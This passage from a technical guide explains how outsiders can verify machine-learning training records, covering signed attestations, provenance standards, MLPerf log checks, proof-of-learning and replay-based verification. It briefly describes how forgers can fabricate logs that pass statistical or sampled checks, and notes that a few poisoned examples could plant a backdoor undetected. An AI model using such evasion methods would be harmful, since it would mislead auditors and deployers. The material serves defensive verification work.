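*Atlas*, a framework from Intel Labs that links one pipeline's log to the next, aims to leave existing pipelines largely unchanged. According to the paper, W&B, Neptune and Kubeflow Pipelines typically provide "only unauthenticated metadata", which makes them less suitable for establishing trust in a pipeline. This criticism is fair from an outsider's point of view, since W&B's account keys, for example, don't give a later recipient a signature to check.

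Atlas still uses this metadata. Its prototype reads Kubeflow's records of executions, artifacts and events, then adds evidence to them. For each stage of a pipeline, it works as follows.

1. A separate container beside the pipeline, the attestation client, hashes every input and asks a verification service to check it.
2. The pipeline's code runs in a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated area that the machine's operator cannot easily read or alter. The hardware measures the software that starts there, which gives the client observed values about the environment.
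3. The client monitors the operations and records changes to weights, settings and data.
4. At the end, it hashes the outputs and signs the whole account with a key generated inside the protected environment.
5. It sends the signed account to a modified version of Rekor.

Each signed account contains the hashes of the accounts for its inputs. If the example team used Atlas, the account for the finished weights would contain the hash of the account for the step-1,500 checkpoint, which would lead to the base model's account if one existed. A verifier can follow this chain as far back as its policy requires.

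This design assumes that cloud providers, model hubs and even the model's producer may be dishonest, but that the transparency service, the verifiers and the hardware can be trusted. It could therefore help a recipient who doesn't trust the example team's administrators, whereas an ordinary orchestrator's signature would not.

Two case studies tested the prototype. One fine-tuned BERT, an older and fairly small language model, and followed it to deployment. The other fine-tuned BGE rerankers, which sort search results by relevance, on Intel Xeon processors. It used versions based on two models of about 2 billion parameters. Training overhead stayed below 8% and came mostly from generating the signed records. It would add less than two hours to the example's 25 hours of training. Checking time grew in proportion to model size, and caching cut it by up to half.

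These figures are preliminary, and the security analysis consists of arguments about each threat rather than attempted attacks. The example run, which uses 32 GPUs on four machines, would also be difficult for Atlas to cover fully. Atlas protected the transfer of data between processor and GPU but still lacked full attestation of the GPU itself, and the paper leaves better support for distributed training to future work. Until Atlas has both, it gives stronger evidence about the software that launched the example's training than about the calculations on the GPUs.

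### OMLMD and Dell's signed events

A team can also add signatures with existing tools for ordinary software. In *Demo 3*, from the OMLMD project, a pipeline runs a short Python script that loads data, trains a model, computes its accuracy and pushes the result to a container registry, a storage service originally meant for packaged software. Tekton Chains, an add-on for the pipeline software Tekton, then produces a signature and an attestation, and a user checks both with a public key.

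Tekton Chains detects finished tasks and signs from outside them, which is useful for a training team because the training script doesn't need the key. The registry stores the model, its metadata and the signatures together, which completes the last step of the conversion. The accuracy is still self-reported, because the training script computes it. The demonstration is also small and runs without a crash, so it doesn't show how the attestation would represent a checkpoint from an earlier job.

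Dell researchers have connected signatures to tracker events more directly. In a talk on October 6, Sun and Evans (2026) named four gaps in current practice: fragmented lineage, training environments that nobody can verify, unsigned models, and pipeline histories that someone could edit without detection. They filled these gaps mostly with existing components. Marquez, a lineage database, stores the links between jobs and data. SLSA and Sigstore cover the finished models, and RATS, an IETF system, provides signed evidence about a machine's state.

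Their own adapters bind events from MLflow and OpenLineage into signed RATS tokens. OpenLineage is a common format for messages about which data a job read and wrote. In the example, a token could tie the event "the restarted job read checkpoint 1,500" to evidence about the software on the machine that reported it. If someone later removed the event or moved the evaluation ahead of the training, a checker could notice that a token was missing or out of order.

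Sun and Evans report that their system detected unverified and out-of-order stages and blocked workflows that lacked the required evidence. Their abstract gives no figures for overhead or detection rate. The approach addresses the weakness that *Atlas* identified in trackers, since the recipient gets authenticated events. However, an MLflow event that records the wrong learning rate would still produce a valid token, because a machine in its expected state can run a script with a faulty logging call.

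### A weak identifier under a strong signature

*ar-io-mlflow*, an early plugin for MLflow from the company behind ar.io, shows the importance of resolving references before signing. A script calls the plugin's `anchor()` function near the end of a run, which hashes the model's files, writes a summary of the run to MLflow and signs a short commitment to that summary. The function then uploads the commitment, about 500 bytes, to Arweave, a storage network designed to keep data permanently.

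Anyone can later check that the summary's SHA-256 digest is unchanged, that the live MLflow run still matches the summary, and that the signature is valid. If a colleague changes a parameter in MLflow's database, the check should fail, which is an improvement over an ordinary MLflow run.

For datasets, however, the plugin commits to the name, the source, MLflow's digest and a hash of the column structure, but not to the rows. Since MLflow's digest of a Hugging Face dataset stops after 10,000 rows, someone could rewrite row 180,000 and the signature would still be valid. A recipient might reasonably but wrongly assume that the signature protected the data. The team can fix this by logging the SHA-256 digest of its data manifest as an MLflow parameter before it calls `anchor()`, since the plugin's commitment covers parameters.

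The example script in the plugin's guide, *Training Provenance*, records an inaccurate dataset source. It loads a table of iris measurements from the scikit-learn library but gives an address at the University of California, Irvine, as the source. According to scikit-learn's documentation, the library's copy differs from the university's in two data points. The error is harmless in a tutorial, but the plugin's signed commitment would cover the inaccurate address, and the signature check would still pass.

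The default signing key is another weak point. The plugin creates it automatically on the user's machine and includes the public key with each signed commitment. Checking the signature against that enclosed key shows only that the holder of some key signed the commitment. A forger could sign a different record with a new key and pass the same check, so the team has to tell recipients through another channel which key it uses. Because `anchor()` runs inside the training process, other code in the process may also be able to read the signing key.

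An auditor can check the signature long after the MLflow server has gone, as the project advertises, but the summary it covers stays in MLflow, so the guide tells teams to back up their MLflow files separately. If a team lost its server, as Neptune's customers did, and had no backup, it would still have a permanent commitment to the record, but nobody could read the record itself.

The plugin is at version 0.1.0, and according to its documentation, the defaults favor easy evaluation over secure production use. The release has stronger provenance than the plugin gives a model by default. PyPI, the public index of Python packages, displays a signed in-toto statement with the release's SHA-256 digest, the source commit and the GitHub workflow that published it. The statement is signed under that workflow's identity and is recorded in Sigstore's log. A user can therefore trace the package to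 a particular repository without relying on a key that came with the package.

### Exporting to W3C PROV

Some teams need their records to work with other research software more than they need a signature. They can use the World Wide Web Consortium's PROV standards, which include the PROV-O vocabulary. Vonderhaar and colleagues list three basic classes: Activity, Entity and Agent. In the example, the restarted training is an activity, the rows, checkpoint and finished weights are entities, and the engineer and cluster software are agents. The relation "used" links the training to the rows and checkpoint, and "wasGeneratedBy" links the weights to the training.

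*Provenance Tracking in Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems* (Padovani, Anantharaj and Fiore, 2025) describes MLflow2PROV, which extracts PROV graphs from existing MLflow experiments and combines them with information from Git. A researcher could then search records from several projects with the same query, even if the teams had named their fields differently. The graph will still lack any details that nobody logged, such as the base model.

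yProv4ML, which Vonderhaar and colleagues used for their line-fitting test, instead writes PROV records during training. As Padovani, Anantharaj and Fiore (2025), in *yProv4ML*, explain, its functions deliberately resemble MLflow's, with calls such as `start_run`, `log_param` and `log_metric`. It also records energy use, environment variables and installed libraries. Each training process can write its own file, and a further file links them into one collection. The example could therefore keep separate accounts from all 32 processes instead of a single loss curve from rank 0. The researchers have used the library on more than 500 GPUs at once.

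Two features of newer versions need care when a team prepares an attestation. A script can now mark each logged item as an input, but anything it doesn't mark counts as an output. If the programmer forgets to mark the base model, the graph will show the training run as its producer. The library can also move long series of metrics into separate compressed files, which in one test replaced a 40-megabyte file with versions of less than 3 megabytes. A signature on the main PROV file then protects the metrics only if that file contains their digests or the team signs the separate files too.

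PROV alone doesn't protect a record from changes or prove who wrote it. An entry naming the engineer as the responsible agent is ordinary text that anyone with access to the file can alter. The simplest remedy is to save the PROV export as a file, list its SHA-256 digest as a byproduct in the in-toto statement, and sign the statement. Recipients can then use SLSA's few fields for automatic checks and the PROV graph to answer detailed questions.

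### Confidential fields

A signed record can contain trade secrets, personal data or customer names. A team can often put a digest of the sensitive value in the public statement and give the value itself only to an auditor, who recomputes the digest and checks that it matches. The easier the value is for someone else to guess, the less protection this gives.

Suppose the team replaces its learning rate with a SHA-256 digest. There are only about 360 values with two significant digits between 0.000001 and 0.01, so a competitor could hash them all and check for a match in a fraction of a second. Hashing the settings together makes guessing slower but still feasible. With 14 plausible batch sizes and 10,000 possible step counts, there are about 50 million combinations. A competitor who knows the file's layout could test them all in under a minute at a million per second.

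Large files are much harder to guess, but a plain digest can still confirm a suspicion.

| Value | What its plain digest can reveal | Safer treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Private training data | Whether someone else's copy is identical | Plain digest, unless outsiders could rebuild the dataset from public sources |
| Public base model | Its name, because hosting sites list the digests of many model files | Name it, or hide it as described below |
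| Commit in a private repository | Very little to people without access to the repository | Plain identifier |
| Learning rate or batch size | The value itself | Digest with a random value |
| Name of an engineer or customer | The name, from a list of candidates | Digest with a random value, or leave it out |
| Times and number of GPUs | The values, and so the approximate cost of training | Leave them out of the public version |

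Hashing each value together with a long random value prevents the auditor from guessing the original value and checking it against the hash, as with the entries in a Merkle tree. Each field needs its own random value, because opening one field would reveal a shared random value and let the auditor guess the others.

Some fields in an in-toto statement can't be hidden this way. Recipients have to match the finished weights against a plain digest, so the subject can't be hidden from someone who has the model. Under SLSA, they also need to compare the external parameters with what they expect, so they have to be able to read them. A team can instead prepare a full statement for auditors and a short public one containing the weights' digest and a commitment, made with a random value, to the full statement.

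Signing can disclose information too. A Sigstore certificate contains the signer's identity, which may be an employee's email address, and entries in Sigstore's public log are permanent. A team that wants to keep its staff anonymous should sign with a service account whose name reveals nothing. Before submitting anything, it should also check whether the log will store the full statement or only its digest. The team has to keep the random values for as long as it keeps the record. If it loses one, an auditor can no longer match the published digest to the learning rate, even if the team still has the correct number.

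## Checking a run record from outside the team

Suppose a hospital is considering the example team's model and hires a reviewer who had no part in training it. The reviewer receives the finished weights, the two signed statements, the exported MLflow record and the SHA-256 manifests. Some checks take minutes and others cost nearly as much as the training, so the reviewer should work in this order:

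1. Match the weights to the statement.
2. Verify the signature and the signer.
3. Fetch the code and data by digest.
4. Test whether the numbers in the record agree with one another.
5. Compare them with records from other systems.
6. Repeat part of the training, if the stakes justify it.

### Weights, signatures, code and data

The reviewer computes the SHA-256 digest of the weight files that the hospital would actually run and compares it with the one in the statement's subject. A mismatch means the statement describes some other file. The cause is often innocent, such as conversion to another format, and the team can then supply the original weights and the conversion script. If it can't, the reviewer doesn't know where the hospital's copy came from, and the remaining checks would concern a different model.

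If the signature check fails, either someone has changed the statement since the team signed it or the copy is damaged. A fresh copy will usually show which. A valid signature from the wrong signer is easier to miss because many tools will report success. The reviewer should learn the expected signer's identity from the hospital's contract or another separate channel, not from the statement. If an engineer signed instead of the cluster, the reviewer should treat the digests as values the engineer reported. If the statement first appeared in the transparency log a week after the hospital's inquiry, the log doesn't protect against edits made before it appeared there.

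Next, the reviewer fetches the recorded commit, hashes the data files and traces the checkpoint at step 1,500 to the earlier statement and the base model. If the base model's publisher lists its own digests, the reviewer can compare against a source the team doesn't control. A mismatch means that a file has changed since training or that the manifest never described the right file. If the team withholds the 250,000 rows, perhaps for good privacy reasons, the reviewer can't test its claim about them.

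### Steps, tokens and hours

Many numbers in a training record constrain one another. The signed statement for the restarted run gives a start time of 08:10 and a finish time of 20:40, which is 45,000 seconds. The run covered 1,500 steps, so each took 30 seconds at most. The timestamps on the loss values should show slightly less than 30 seconds per step, because loading the model and saving checkpoints also take time.

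To test whether the hardware could have done the work, the reviewer needs two more figures, both invented here. Rows contain 500 tokens on average (tokens are the word fragments that the model processes), and each GPU can perform at most 300 trillion operations per second. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token. With a batch size of 256 rows, the calculation is:

- **Tokens per step:** 256 × 500 = 128,000
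- **Operations per step:** 6 × 7 billion × 128,000 ≈ 5.4 million billion
- **GPU time per step:** 32 GPUs × 30 seconds = 960 GPU-seconds
- **Speed of each GPU:** about 5.6 trillion operations per second, or 1.9% of the maximum

That is suspiciously slow. One possible explanation is padding, in which a script adds blank tokens to short rows to make all rows the same length. If the example script pads each row to 8,192 tokens (another invented figure), each GPU performs about 92 trillion operations per second, or 31% of its maximum, which is ordinary. The reviewer can check the committed code for padding. If there is none, the GPUs had time to process about 16 times as many tokens as were recorded, and the team should explain what the GPUs were doing. Slow storage could explain the gap, in which case power readings should show that the GPUs were often idle.

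An impossibly fast run is much stronger evidence. If the record listed a time of 30 minutes for the padded run, each GPU would have had to work at more than seven times its maximum speed, so at least one figure would have to be wrong.

The crash allows another test, because steps 1,501 to 1,700 should have two loss values each. If the restart restored everything, the two series should be almost identical. A visible difference means something changed, such as the data order or the optimizer's internal state.

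The same arithmetic works on a real model. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, describe a 1.6-billion-parameter language model that the company Gensyn trained on 400 billion tokens so that outsiders could audit it. The run used three batch sizes:

| Tokens processed in the stage | Tokens per step | Steps implied |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 3,145,728 | 1,271.6 |
| 356 billion | 4,718,592 | 75,446.2 |
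| 40 billion | 9,437,184 | 4,238.6 |

The total is 80,956.4 steps, and the paper reports 80,957. At the reported median step times, the last two stages would take 26.8 of the 27.8 days of active training, which leaves a day for the first stage, repeated steps and delays. The model trained at about 5% of the GPUs' theoretical speed because of its unusual software, so a low speed alone isn't proof that a team did undeclared work.

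Such checks catch mistakes and careless forgeries, but someone can also invent numbers that agree with each other. *SciCheck* simulated a cheat who trained for only part of a run and filled in the rest by copying earlier training statistics with a little noise. Three statistical detectors rated a random fabricated run as more suspicious than a random honest one at most 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

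### Records kept by other systems

A forger has a harder task if the numbers must also match records held elsewhere. Four kinds are often available.

| Record | What it can confirm | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Job scheduler | The launch command, the machines, the start and end times, and the restart | What the script did once it started |
| Storage access log | Which files the job's account read and wrote, and when | Whether training used those files, or data from elsewhere |
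| Billing | The type of machine and the hours used | Which job used them |
| Code-hosting log | That the commit existed by the time someone uploaded it | Whether the job ran that commit |

In the example, the bill should include about 853 GPU-hours, with 453 from before the crash and 400 from after it. If the cloud company charged for 1,400, the other 547 might have gone to failed attempts, another project or an undeclared stage of training. The scheduler's job list should help show which. A bill for only 300 GPU-hours would mean the team trained partly on other machines or did less training than it reported.

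Storage logs are the most useful of the four for questions about data. A log might show that the restarted job read the step-1,500 checkpoint, the declared data files and a folder of customer emails that appears nowhere in the run record. This wouldn't prove that the job trained on the emails, but it would give the reviewer a specific question to ask. A log with no such entry is weaker evidence that the emails weren't used, since the job could have read a copy on a local disk. Storage services often leave logging of individual reads off, so teams may have to turn it on before training.

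For code, the reviewer should ask the hosting service when it received the commit, because the date in the commit is supplied by whoever made it. If the commit was uploaded after training, it may still be genuine, but the hosting service can't confirm that it existed before then.

These checks assume that different people control the records. The example team runs its own cluster, and a single administrator may be able to edit the scheduler's database, the storage logs and the MLflow server. In that case, agreement among the three is weak evidence that the administrator hasn't tampered with them, though it still helps to rule out accidents. The reviewer should look for at least one outside record, such as a cloud invoice or a code-hosting log, and get it directly from the provider because a forwarded copy is easy to edit. A team that owns its machines has no cloud invoice, so early commitments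 in a transparency log become more important.

### How MLPerf checks training logs

Companies already submit training logs as evidence to MLPerf Training, a benchmark of how quickly systems can train certain models. MLCommons (2026), the consortium that runs it, announced the results of version 6.0 on June 16.

An MLPerf submission includes the code, a description of the hardware and software, and a log of every run. Each log line records one event, such as the start of the run or an accuracy score, with a timestamp and the line of source code that wrote it. The rules from round 4.0 require code that lets a reviewer verify the preprocessing, data order, starting weights, optimizer and settings. Reviewers can compare each log entry with the code that produced it, so they don't have to rely on the log alone.

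Programs make the first checks of a run record. MLCommons' *MLPerf Logging* lists separate tools for checking the log, the system description and the speed of convergence, or how much training the model needed to reach the target quality. Another tool runs all three checks on a complete submission.

The convergence check compares a submission with reference convergence points, which come from repeated runs of the official code. According to Dell Technologies' *mlperf training introduction*, the check is meant to catch submissions that converge faster than the reference. In the version 5.1 benchmark based on the language model Llama 3.1 8B, MLCommons lets submitters adjust only the batch size, the learning rate and the length of the warm-up, during which the learning rate rises. A submission that converges on much less data than the reference might therefore have had an undeclared advantage.

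A run that fails a comparison with reference runs might still be honest, because the fault can lie in the reference as well as in the run. In the GitHub report *Llama3.1-8B converges faster than the RCPs*, psyhtest posted the output of a failed check. The 20 reference runs needed 215,040 training examples on average, and the checker rejected any average below 206,333. The submission needed 180,576, or 16% fewer than the reference. The proposed remedies were to make the model learn more slowly, by lengthening the warm-up and adjusting the learning rate, or to have NVIDIA submit new reference points.

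MLCommons also allows for ordinary variation between runs. According to its *Benchmark Suite Results*, each system trains the model several times, and the final score is an average that leaves out the fastest and slowest runs. Even so, most results can vary by about 5%. Except in the high-performance-computing benchmarks, MLCommons adjusts a run's time to the expected number of passes through the training data if the run converges in fewer passes than the reference with the same settings.

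People then review the submissions that pass the automated checks. Under MLPerf's round 4.0 rules, every submitter must examine at least one other submission and can file objections that cite the offending lines of code. A committee that includes the submitters decides disputed cases, and its members may vote even on their own entries. The rules rely on competing interests rather than excluding anyone with a stake. The code and results become public only when the results are released, and the committee's discussions stay confidential.

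The hospital's reviewer can borrow MLPerf's fixed list of log entries and its practice of reading the code beside the log. The convergence check is harder to borrow because it needs reference runs. MLPerf has official ones on a known dataset, but nobody outside the example team has trained this model on these 250,000 rows. The reviewer could create a reference by repeating the training, but that would take as much computing as the original run.

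### Published logs of open models

Some developers publish enough for anyone to review a training run. The nonprofit institute Ai2 released its Olmo 3 models with the data for each training stage, the training and evaluation code, and training logs. An outsider can search the data for a particular document and check whether the settings in the code fit the loss curves.

LLM360, a research project that began publishing models in 2023, released its 7-billion-parameter model Amber with 360 checkpoints and the training data in the order the model processed it. The data files correspond to the intervals between checkpoints, so a reviewer can resume training from one checkpoint on the data that followed it and see whether the result comes close to the next checkpoint.

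Marin, an open project whose largest model has 32 billion parameters, documents its decisions especially thoroughly. Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) describes the weights, code, data recipes and "every experimental detour" as public. Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* links many experiments to a GitHub discussion, a W&B report and a data browser. These links help an outsider find the code that produced a loss curve, because W&B hides the commit.

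Marin planned to change its training while it was under way, and its retrospective explains the changes. Marin reports that the loss became unstable between about steps 70,000 and 80,000. A reviewer can look for the same episode in the W&B logs and check whether the settings changed when Marin says they did. The reviewer could also ask about any unexplained jump elsewhere. But even Marin qualifies its claim about the model's data, stating on the model card that "to the best of our knowledge" the model has none from after July 2024.

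| Model | Useful check for an outsider | What the outsider still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | Search the published data; compare the code with the logs | That the developers published all the data they used |
| Amber | Retrain between two checkpoints and compare the weights | That small differences come from hardware |
| Marin 32B | Match documented changes to the W&B curves | That the team documented every change |
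| Open-1B | Repeat individual steps and require identical results | Any step that nobody has repeated |

### Proof-of-learning and the attacks on it

The check on Amber's checkpoints follows an idea from a 2020 paper, *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks*. The paper proposed that a trainer hash its saved checkpoints into a tree. A verifier would then choose some of the intervals between checkpoints, rerun the training in those intervals and check that the hashes matched. However, the hashes will not match if the recomputed weights differ by even one bit.

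Jia and colleagues allowed for small differences in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021). They wanted to help a model's owner prove ownership after a theft, and to let someone who distributes training among many workers check each worker's contribution. The method works as follows:

1. The trainer saves the weights every *k* steps, along with the settings, the order of the data and signatures for the data.
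2. The verifier checks that the starting weights are plausible.
3. For each pass over the data, the verifier finds the intervals in which the weights changed most.
4. The verifier loads the checkpoint at the start of each chosen interval, repeats the *k* steps on the recorded data and measures the distance between the new weights and the saved ones.
5. If any distance exceeds a tolerance, written δ, the proof fails.

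The tolerance has to be larger than the differences between honest repetitions and much smaller than the distance between two separately trained models, so Jia and colleagues' method depends on a wide gap between those two quantities. With any tolerance, a forger's results can differ somewhat from honest ones and still pass, and if the rule for choosing intervals is published, the forger can learn from it which ones matter most.

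*"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) and *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) exploited such weaknesses to show that a cheat could prepare records that passed the check with less work than honest training. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), which considers how governments might verify limits on large training runs, acknowledges these attacks. It adds that a developer probably won't show a verifier its data or weights, so the verifier may have to arrange the replay without seeing either.

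### Exact replay

Honest repetitions of a training run differ mainly because of rounding. Computers store most numbers to limited precision, so the order in which numbers are added can change the answer. In a common 64-bit format, adding 1 to 10¹⁶ and then subtracting 10¹⁶ gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding. Starting with 10¹⁶, subtracting 10¹⁶ and then adding 1 gives 1. A GPU adds thousands of numbers in parallel, and different models of GPU combine them in different orders.

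Fixed random seeds and special settings can make training repeatable on one platform and software release. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) explains that they generally don't guarantee bit-for-bit identical results on a different type of GPU or a newer software release. Google DeepMind trained its first Gemini model on fully deterministic infrastructure, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), so large developers can make training repeatable when they control the machines.

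Donaghy and colleagues went further with Open-1B, using software that adds numbers in the same order and handles very small numbers and random draws identically on NVIDIA GPUs, Apple chips and ordinary processors. The order of the training data doesn't depend on the number of machines. An auditor can therefore repeat the work of all 48 GPUs one after another on a single device and require exactly the same result, which leaves no margin of error for a forger to exploit.

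The run also provided an unplanned test of this property. Engineering problems split it into seven parts, each restarted from an earlier checkpoint. After every restart, the team compared the hashes of the repeated steps with the originals. The example team could compare only loss values for its 200 repeated steps, which is a much cruder test.

Supporting exact replay slows training. On the full cluster, Open-1B's software ran about five times slower than an optimized version. Donaghy and colleagues trained the model on a tenth as many tokens as a comparable Olmo model, and it did worse on most benchmarks. An auditor with one GPU would need about 15 minutes to replay a typical step but 2.4 years to replay the whole run, based on the speed each GPU reached in a one-machine test. The plan is for many volunteers to check different steps, so the assurance depends on how many steps they cover.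 Auditors also rely on Gensyn's library of arithmetic operations, which the paper describes as proprietary.

*Hawkeye* (2026) reproduces an NVIDIA GPU's matrix multiplication, the main operation in training, bit for bit on a CPU, so the trainer doesn't have to change any software. The verifier needs to know which GPU the trainer used, which makes the hardware field in the run record essential. The verifier would also have to reproduce the rest of each training step.

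### Replay with a measured tolerance

When exact replay isn't possible, the reviewer can measure how much honest runs differ. In *SciCheck*, a verifier repeats a short segment of training and calculates

e = ‖ŵ − w′‖ / ‖ŵ − w‖

Here w is the saved weights at the start of the segment, w′ is the trainer's claimed weights at the end, and ŵ is the verifier's own result. An honest segment gives an error close to 0. If the trainer skipped the work and resubmitted the starting weights, the error is 1. The verifier sets the tolerance at ten times the largest error found when repeating segments of a separate honest run.

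The test rejected every run with poisoned labels or altered gradients (the changes to the weights computed from each batch of data). It missed 31% to 49% of runs with a fabricated final tenth, mostly because none of the ten randomly chosen segments came from that part. If a share *s* of the segments is fake and the verifier checks *k* of them, the chance of catching at least one fake is about 1 − (1 − *s*)*ᵏ*. The verifier would need to check 29 segments to catch a fake tenth 95% of the time. The trainer must commit to the entire run before learning which segments the verifier will check.

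One miss occurred even though the verifier selected a partly fabricated segment. The first 35 of the segment's 50 steps were genuine, and its error of 0.58 was within that model's tolerance of 0.65, so it passed. Tolerances for the image classifiers ranged from 0.05 to 0.84 because their GPU calculations weren't exactly repeatable. The largest model had about 500,000 parameters and the example's has 14,000 times as many, so these error rates may not carry over.

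*OVIG* compares gradients instead of weights, and uses the whole distribution of differences so that averaging doesn't hide a large change to a few parameters. It calibrated the limits on acceptable differences with honest runs on different hardware and tested them on ten GPUs. In fixed configurations, the limits wrongly rejected fewer than 0.5% of honest intervals. None of the tested attacks succeeded, even when the attacker knew the limits, while proof-of-learning and two other methods each failed in at least one setting. OVIG added 14.3% to the computation, not counting calibration. It assumes that the calibration is honest and does not cover attacks on the optimizer's stored state, so the hospital's reviewer would need to control the calibration and check the stored state separately.

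Both methods sample the run, which makes a small, targeted change hard to find. In SciCheck's tests, the verifier would have had a 1.5% to 12% chance of selecting a single tampered segment. Donaghy and colleagues note that a few examples can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a particular input triggers.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that records every training update. A program running alongside the training job stores short fingerprints of the weights, optimizer state and data before and after each step. It also replays a random sample of steps and signs the chain of entries. A verifier can later ask whether training used a particular piece of data or left it out. For a model with 2 billion parameters, the system increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%.

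The recording program runs on the trainer's own machine, and disguised code protects its keys. Liu and Sharma describe it as an engineering assumption that the trainer can't copy, imitate or modify the program. If the example team could break the disguise, it could sign false entries. The system therefore suits a reviewer who trusts the protected program more than they trust the team, much as Atlas suits one who trusts the hardware.

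### Replaying part of the example run

The example's checkpoints limit what the reviewer can repeat. Each is 14 gigabytes, which is just enough to hold the model's 7 billion weights at two bytes each. Adam, a common optimizer, also keeps two running averages for every weight, which would add 56 gigabytes at four bytes each. Unless the team stored these averages elsewhere, the reviewer can't faithfully resume training from most of the checkpoints.

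The reviewer can probably repeat training from the base model or the step-1,500 checkpoint without a saved optimizer state. Training began from the base model with a new optimizer, and a restart from weights alone at step 1,500 would have created another. The reviewer can therefore repeat steps 1,501 to 3,000 and compare the weights at steps 2,000, 2,500 and 3,000, the last of which is the model that the hospital would use. This takes 400 GPU-hours, or $1,200 at an invented price of $3 per GPU-hour. That seems reasonable for a model that will affect patients, but excessive for one that sorts the hospital's internal mail.

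If the team had saved the full state every 50 steps, the reviewer could choose from 60 short segments instead. Repeating 23 of them would give a 95% chance of catching a run in which six were fake. Doing so would take about 307 GPU-hours, which saves little here but would save far more on a longer run.

Before accusing the team over a failed replay, the reviewer should check the software versions, GPU type and random seeds, then repeat the calculation in case a hardware fault caused the mismatch. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes such faults as very rare and recommends occasionally recomputing when large discrepancies appear. If the difference remains well outside the tolerance, the recorded code, data and settings did not produce these weights. In the example, the cause could be the row filter that an engineer forgot to commit. The team could supply the missing edit, and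 the reviewer could rerun the segment.

### Evidence for common claims

The claim that a team used no other data is the hardest to support. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) calls membership in a training set "an inherently fuzzy concept", and the hospital and the team might disagree about whether a translated or lightly edited document counts as other data. For a fine-tuned model, the claim can cover only the fine-tuning data unless the base model's developer can provide similar evidence.

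The table gives the minimum evidence needed to support each claim about the example. Where an entry mentions the platform, the reviewer must have reason to trust the people who run it.

| Claim | Least evidence that supports it |
|---|---|
| "These are the weights in the statement" | A matching SHA-256 digest and a valid signature from the expected signer |
| "This code was used" | A platform-signed statement that the job started from this commit, with no uncommitted changes |
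| "These 250,000 rows were used" | A manifest that the platform computed before training, plus the loader's count of rows or a successful replay |
| "No other data was used" | A platform that blocked all undeclared inputs, or an unbroken record of every update with every step replayed; the same for the base model if the claim includes it |
| "These weights came from this run" | An output digest that the platform computed when the job ended, or a replay that finishes close to these weights |
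| "Training took 853 GPU-hours" | Scheduler and billing records that agree, at least one of them from outside the team |
| "The record has not changed since training" | A digest or log root that an outsider has held since training ended |
| "The validation loss is 1.9" | The reviewer's own evaluation of the weights on data with the recorded digest |
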